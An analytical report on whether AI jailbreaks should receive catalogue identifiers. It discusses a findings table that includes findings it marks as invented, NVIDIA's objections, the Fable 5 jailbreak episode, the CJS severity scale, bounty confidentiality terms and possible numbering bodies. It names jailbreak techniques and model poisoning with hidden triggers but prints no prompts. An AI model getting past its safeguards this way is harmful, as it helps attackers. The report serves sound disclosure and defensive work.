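The dated findings sit underneath. A and B come from published work, while C, D and E are invented:

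| Finding | System and access route | Date | Test | Successes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ChatGPT, version and route not given | Published April 2025 | CERT Coordination Center; attempts, settings and judge not given | Not given | Reported as affected |
| B | Qwen3-8B, downloadable model | Published October 2026 | Nguyen and colleagues; 50 requests, one answer each, temperature 0.6 | 25 with a language model as judge, 0 with a trained classifier | Disputed |
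| C | Model M, 3 November snapshot, programming interface | 10 November 2026 | 300 attempts (30 requests, 10 times each), temperature 1; two human judges | 15 | Affected |
| D | Same snapshot, developer's chat app | 10 November 2026 | Same prompts and judges, app's default settings | 0 | Not reproduced |
| E | Model M, 1 December snapshot, programming interface | None | None | None | Unknown |

Finding C is a success rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8% if the attempts are independent. For D, the interval's upper limit is about 1%. The app may have a filter that the programming interface lacks, so a company that builds its own product on Model M should pay more attention to C. Nobody has tested the December snapshot, and the record doesn't apply the November result to it.

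The restricted material would include the exact prompts, the answers and the scoring records. Maple and colleagues already publish only general results from their benchmark and keep the rest for authorised auditors and researchers. They want to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training a model on the test prompts and raising its score without improving its safeguards. The public entry could include a digital fingerprint of the prompt file, so that two authorised testers could confirm they had used the same prompts.

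The last field in the family entry keeps old citations working. If editors decided that 0DIN's "Choose Your Own Adventure" tactic was nested fiction, the tactic's entry would keep its number and point to this one. If they later split nested fiction into two families, EXAMPLE-JB-0001 would stay online with links to both. They would then have to reassign each finding by checking its prompts. They could do this for C and D but perhaps not for A, since the public note doesn't include the prompts.

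## Would identifiers do enough good to justify them?

Identifiers for jailbreaks would probably do some good, mainly by letting companies, governments and researchers confirm that they are discussing the same technique. Many of the other benefits people hope for, such as a warning to every affected vendor, depend on an organisation that collects reports and follows up when it gets no reply. Identifiers would also create work. Filling in the sample record for Inception would take hundreds of test runs, which somebody would have to repeat whenever a model changed.

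### NVIDIA's two questions

The most detailed argument against giving identifiers to flaws in models is NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from September 2025. Before assigning a CVE identifier to a model, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, and that an identifier that only restates a known class of attack "adds no actionable value".

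NVIDIA compares jailbreaking a model to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts data from a database through a website that doesn't check its inputs. The database is working as designed, so the CVE identifier belongs to the website. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is likewise only applying its parameters as trained, and that the fault lies with the application that failed to detect or limit hostile queries.

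This is a weak answer to the first question. A program with a buffer overflow also runs its code exactly as written, but people call the overflow a flaw because the developer intended the program to do something else. Developers likewise intend chat models to refuse malicious requests. Refusal training is meant to teach a model to recognize those requests, whereas databases are not expected to judge whether a query is malicious.

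NVIDIA has a stronger case on the second question. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. If every model can be jailbroken, recording that a particular model can be jailbroken adds no information.

But the proof means that every model has some jailbreak that works on it, while NVIDIA's argument depends on something close to the claim that any given jailbreak works on every model. FAR.AI's tests of Grok, Gemini, Claude and GPT models showed that this claim is false, and a company choosing between those models could use the results.

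### Hosted models and open weights

A company's options for dealing with a jailbreak depend on who runs the model. Only the developer can change a hosted model. A company with a tutoring app built on ChatGPT has no patch to install, so it can't use a CVE identifier in the usual way, by matching it to a software inventory and upgrading. NVIDIA's objection is therefore fairly strong for hosted models.

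The company can still add its own filter, limit the tools the model can use or change supplier. NVIDIA argues that the fault lies in the application, which would make this the company's job. But nobody can filter for a technique they haven't heard of, so the argument against identifiers for models is also a reasonable argument for warning the people who build on those models.

Open weights are a better fit for CVE. A weights file stays the same until somebody edits it, so a record can identify the exact file, and a test result is useful to anyone who runs that file unmodified. The developer can release a better version but can't recall the old one, so every deployer has to decide whether to replace it, much as Log4j users did.

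Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing, so they have little need of a jailbreak. A catalogue record would therefore help only against people who reach the model through somebody else's product, such as members of the public using a hospital's chatbot.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned models. An attacker who tampers with the training data can plant a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. The trigger is in one set of weights and its copies, so people can deal with it by no longer using those weights. NVIDIA accepts that a CVE identifier may be worthwhile in such cases, though it would often prefer checks on where the data and files came from.

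An ordinary jailbreak of open weights has some of the same features. Testers can reproduce it on a particular file, and users can respond by replacing the file. The main differences are that nobody planted the weakness and that other models probably share it.

### Would jailbreaks swamp the CVE list?

The CVE Program is already struggling with volume. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

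Forecasters kept underestimating the number of CVEs in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported a February forecast of 50,000 from FIRST, an association of incident response teams, and a later forecast of 70,135 from Jerry Gamblin, then an engineer at Cisco. In June, Help Net Security published *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*.

Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At the CVE Program's July forum, some participants said they were getting ten times as many reports as before. Many of these were duplicates or well-written accounts of flaws that turned out not to be real, and people described backlogs and burnout.

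Jailbreaks would add little to the total. 0DIN's whole collection has 882 entries, including the hidden ones. That is less than 1% of this year's CVEs, or about two and a half days of disclosures at August's rate.

The number becomes unmanageable only if CNAs count individual prompts, which people can now find very quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different forbidden requests. But in April, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the US think tank CNAS. A list of prompts could never keep up, but most new prompts wouldn't need a new entry in a list of families.

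The work each entry requires is a bigger problem than the number of entries. A CNA can often confirm a software flaw by running one demonstration. To confirm a jailbreak, it needs to make repeated attempts and have someone judge the answers, and it may then need a Root to rule on whether the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. The people who would do this work already have a backlog.

In a forum talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Gamblin replied that CVE exists to solve a naming problem, so a longer list isn't a catastrophe. Only a small fraction of the flaws need urgent attention anyway. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck puts the share that attackers exploit at about 1.4%. Gamblin has a point about the list, but his argument is less reassuring for whoever has to write the entries, since a hasty entry for a jailbreak is likely to be too vague to distinguish it from similar ones.

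### What a number would add

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that the present arrangements don't work. Rich Barton-Cooper tests models for jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both would benefit from better reporting terms, so they aren't neutral, but they give concrete examples.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products, which let users mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it.

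An identifier wouldn't have made xAI reply, but if a coordinator such as CERT/CC had handled the jailbreak, a public record could have shown that xAI knew about it and when it found out. The other vendors could also have tested their own models.

CERT/CC warned vendors about Inception without assigning a CVE identifier, so such warnings don't require one. An identifier becomes useful afterwards, when a vendor hears about the same jailbreak from CERT/CC, a bounty hunter and a competitor. The vendor could use it to see that all three reports describe one technique, and investigate it once. Credit doesn't require an identifier either, since AVID already names the researcher behind Incremental Table Completion. An agreed identifier would mainly make it easier to see who reported a technique first.

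Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want public figures on how common jailbreaks are in each model, how severe they are and how long developers take to fix them. A shared identifier would matter more for these figures. If one developer fixed a jailbreak in four days and another took ninety, the comparison would be fair only if both were fixing the same technique. At present, nobody outside those developers could tell whether they were.

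Developers have a reason to avoid such a record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a developer's documentation of risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A public entry showing when a developer first heard about a jailbreak could provide such evidence. In a voluntary scheme, the slowest developers would have the most reason to stay out, so the recorded average time to fix would probably be shorter than the true average.

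### The Fable 5 jailbreak

The clearest test of this came in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was open only to a few trusted partners. On the night of 11 June, Amazon called US officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

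Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using the models.

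Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic called it narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence. According to CNAS, the administration replied that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions any defender would ask, and that the model was meant for such questions. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access.

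In Amazon's report, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier. The company says it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after what CyberScoop describes as weeks of negotiation, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

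### Would an identifier have helped?

Public accounts of the episode don't make clear how many jailbreaks there were. CNAS says that researchers at Amazon and several other companies jailbroke Fable 5. Axios says that the other companies called officials, but not that they had found anything themselves. It would be much more alarming if six companies had each found a different way past the safeguards than if they had all passed on the same report.

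Amazon wouldn't confirm that it had tested Anthropic's models for jailbreaks at all, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator has also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, so "the Fable 5 jailbreak" could mean at least two things. If each jailbreak had its own number, officials and reporters could have said which one they meant.

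An identifier would still be useful now. Anthropic describes the technique it fixed as the one in Amazon's report, which few outsiders have read. A researcher who finds something similar can't tell whether it is a new technique or one of the rare cases that the classifier misses.

An identifier probably couldn't have prevented the shutdown, though. Only about a day passed between Amazon's call and the loss of access. Under the CVE Program's rules, a supplier with the right of first refusal can take 72 hours just to respond to a request. CVE identifiers are also for flaws that somebody intends to make public, and on that Friday the jailbreak presumably still worked. CERT/CC can work on a case privately, as it did for 45 days with Time Bandit, but nothing suggests that the White House would have waited.

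An identifier would not have settled the argument about severity either, and it might have started another about whether there was a vulnerability at all. Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and says the jailbreak got no further than that margin. By Moussouris's account, Fable 5 was doing what it should. Somebody would have had to decide whether this was a vulnerability before assigning a number, while the supplier and national security officials disagreed.

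The government also seems to have worried more about the model than about the technique. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they hadn't reached the level of Mythos. If that is right, the same jailbreak could be an emergency on one model and trivial on another, and a catalogue entry that described only the technique wouldn't show the difference.

### Why a severity score can't be a name

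Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a common way to grade jailbreaks. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth of capability gain* is how many different targets or offensive tasks it works on.
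- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, evaluators can raise the calculated level, for example because the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

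Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell. If a jailbroken model had discovered that flaw in December 2021, when, in the example, no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large. The same discovery today would bring no gain because every scanner already detects the flaw, so the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

A score that changes over time makes sense for deciding how quickly to respond, but it can't serve as a name, because a name has to keep referring to the same thing. A jailbreak rated CJS-3 in January could be CJS-0 by June if a competitor had released a better model in between, and a dozen unrelated jailbreaks could be CJS-3 on the same day. Anthropic's own example depends on a stable name, since readers have to know which flaw "Log4Shell" is before they can follow how its score changes.

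A catalogue would also affect the scores of the jailbreaks in it. A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, so an entry detailed enough to reproduce a secret jailbreak would raise that jailbreak's severity score. An entry with only one general sentence shouldn't raise it much.

The scale might not have resolved the dispute in June either. Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so by Anthropic's tests the capability gain was presumably zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. That score restates Anthropic's side of the argument, and an official who distrusted the tests would distrust the score too.

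Resilient Cyber raises the same concern more generally and doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. It would prefer the work to move to a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit. OWASP has its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, now at version 0.8. Resilient Cyber also wants scores to reflect what the jailbroken model can reach.

CNAS has proposed four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth means whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent, and the CJS scale has no direct equivalent. Of the three methods, only 0DIN's JEF score gives extra points for the number of vendors affected. The three could easily rank the same two jailbreaks differently.

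In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still called CJS an early draft. No later version seems to have appeared, and there is no sign that another developer or a government has formally adopted it.

### Findings that nobody may publish

A public catalogue can only include jailbreaks that somebody is free to report. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to either company, researchers must apply to join a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement.

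Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express ...". OpenAI's terms are just as broad: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

Keeping a jailbreak secret makes sense while it still works but is harder to justify once it has been resolved. A technique that one developer has blocked may still work on another's model, but that is a reason to tell the other developer rather than keep it secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the terms don't clearly allow participants to tell other developers.

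These agreements would also distort any public count. The jailbreaks with the worst potential consequences are the least likely to appear. A developer with strict terms would also have fewer entries than an equally vulnerable one with loose terms, so a buyer who compared them by number of entries would prefer the more secretive developer.

Some researchers refuse to sign the programmes' agreements. Others skip the programmes and post their jailbreaks on X, which gives the developer no time to respond. A catalogue could include those jailbreaks, but attackers would already have seen them.

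Since the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic has run a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, report the same jailbreak to other vendors and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes, since weapons of mass destruction are no smaller a risk than cyberattacks.

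They would limit confidentiality to full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could tell governments and other affected developers immediately, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could then publish nearly everything a catalogue entry needs.

### Who could assign the numbers?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would take reports from vetted researchers year-round. It would grade each jailbreak against one rubric and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release statistics. They don't mention identifiers, but an organisation that tracked one jailbreak across several developers would need an internal number for it, which it could publish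 when the embargo ended.

CNAS wants the government to do a similar job. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from across the industry and authorise public disclosure. This might have helped in June, when officials had to act on a report within a day. But foreign developers might hesitate to tell the NSA about the worst flaws in their models.

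The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has a confidential channel for sharing jailbreaks. Its members Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have shared collections of them, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. So Amazon and Anthropic were both in an agreement covering jailbreaks when Amazon called the White House. Nobody has said publicly whether Amazon tried the Forum's channel first.

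The Frontier Model Forum would probably resist turning its information-sharing arrangement into a public register. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to reporting duties. Members may also use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes. Private identifiers would fit that arrangement, and the Forum could later release some of them with a short description.

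Another option is GCVE, the European catalogue, whose independent numbering authorities each have their own numeric identifier. A group of jailbreak researchers could apply to become an authority, and presumably wouldn't have to persuade the CVE Program that a jailbreak is a vulnerability. GCVE's record format also allows extensions that other software can safely ignore, so the group could add fields for the number of attempts or the judging method. GCVE already has an AI extension, described in *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026), but its purpose is to mark where AI helped to write or analyse a record.

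The six candidates compare roughly like this:

| Who would assign | What it already has | Could it number a jailbreak before publication? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE Program | Identifiers that security tools everywhere can read | Yes, if somebody intends to disclose it | Members disagree about what counts, and records need a named product |
| CERT/CC | VU# numbers and a platform for contacting vendors | Yes | Its jailbreak notes say little about versions or fixes |
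| Independent clearinghouse | Nothing yet | Yes, under the proposal | Depends on developers' money and cooperation |
| Frontier Model Forum | A sharing agreement between six companies | Yes, for members | DeepSeek, Mistral and X, all affected by Inception, are outside it |
| AVID | Numbered jailbreak reports with model names | Not obviously | No role in getting fixes, and no new reports listed since March |
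| Authority under GCVE | A record format that it can extend | Depends on the authority | Two authorities could number the same technique |

CERT/CC looks like the best choice for now. It has coordinated disclosure since 1988, no developer owns it, and it can publish a note whether or not the vendors agree that they have a vulnerability. It can also add a CVE identifier when part of the problem is an ordinary software flaw, such as ChatGPT's failure to stop an answer it had already flagged.

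CERT/CC would have to change how it numbers jailbreaks. VU#667211 covers two techniques, so it would need to give each technique its own number and keep that number when a later note adds more models. Staffing may be a harder problem, because CERT/CC published notes on three jailbreaks in 2025 and 0DIN alone has hundreds waiting to become public.
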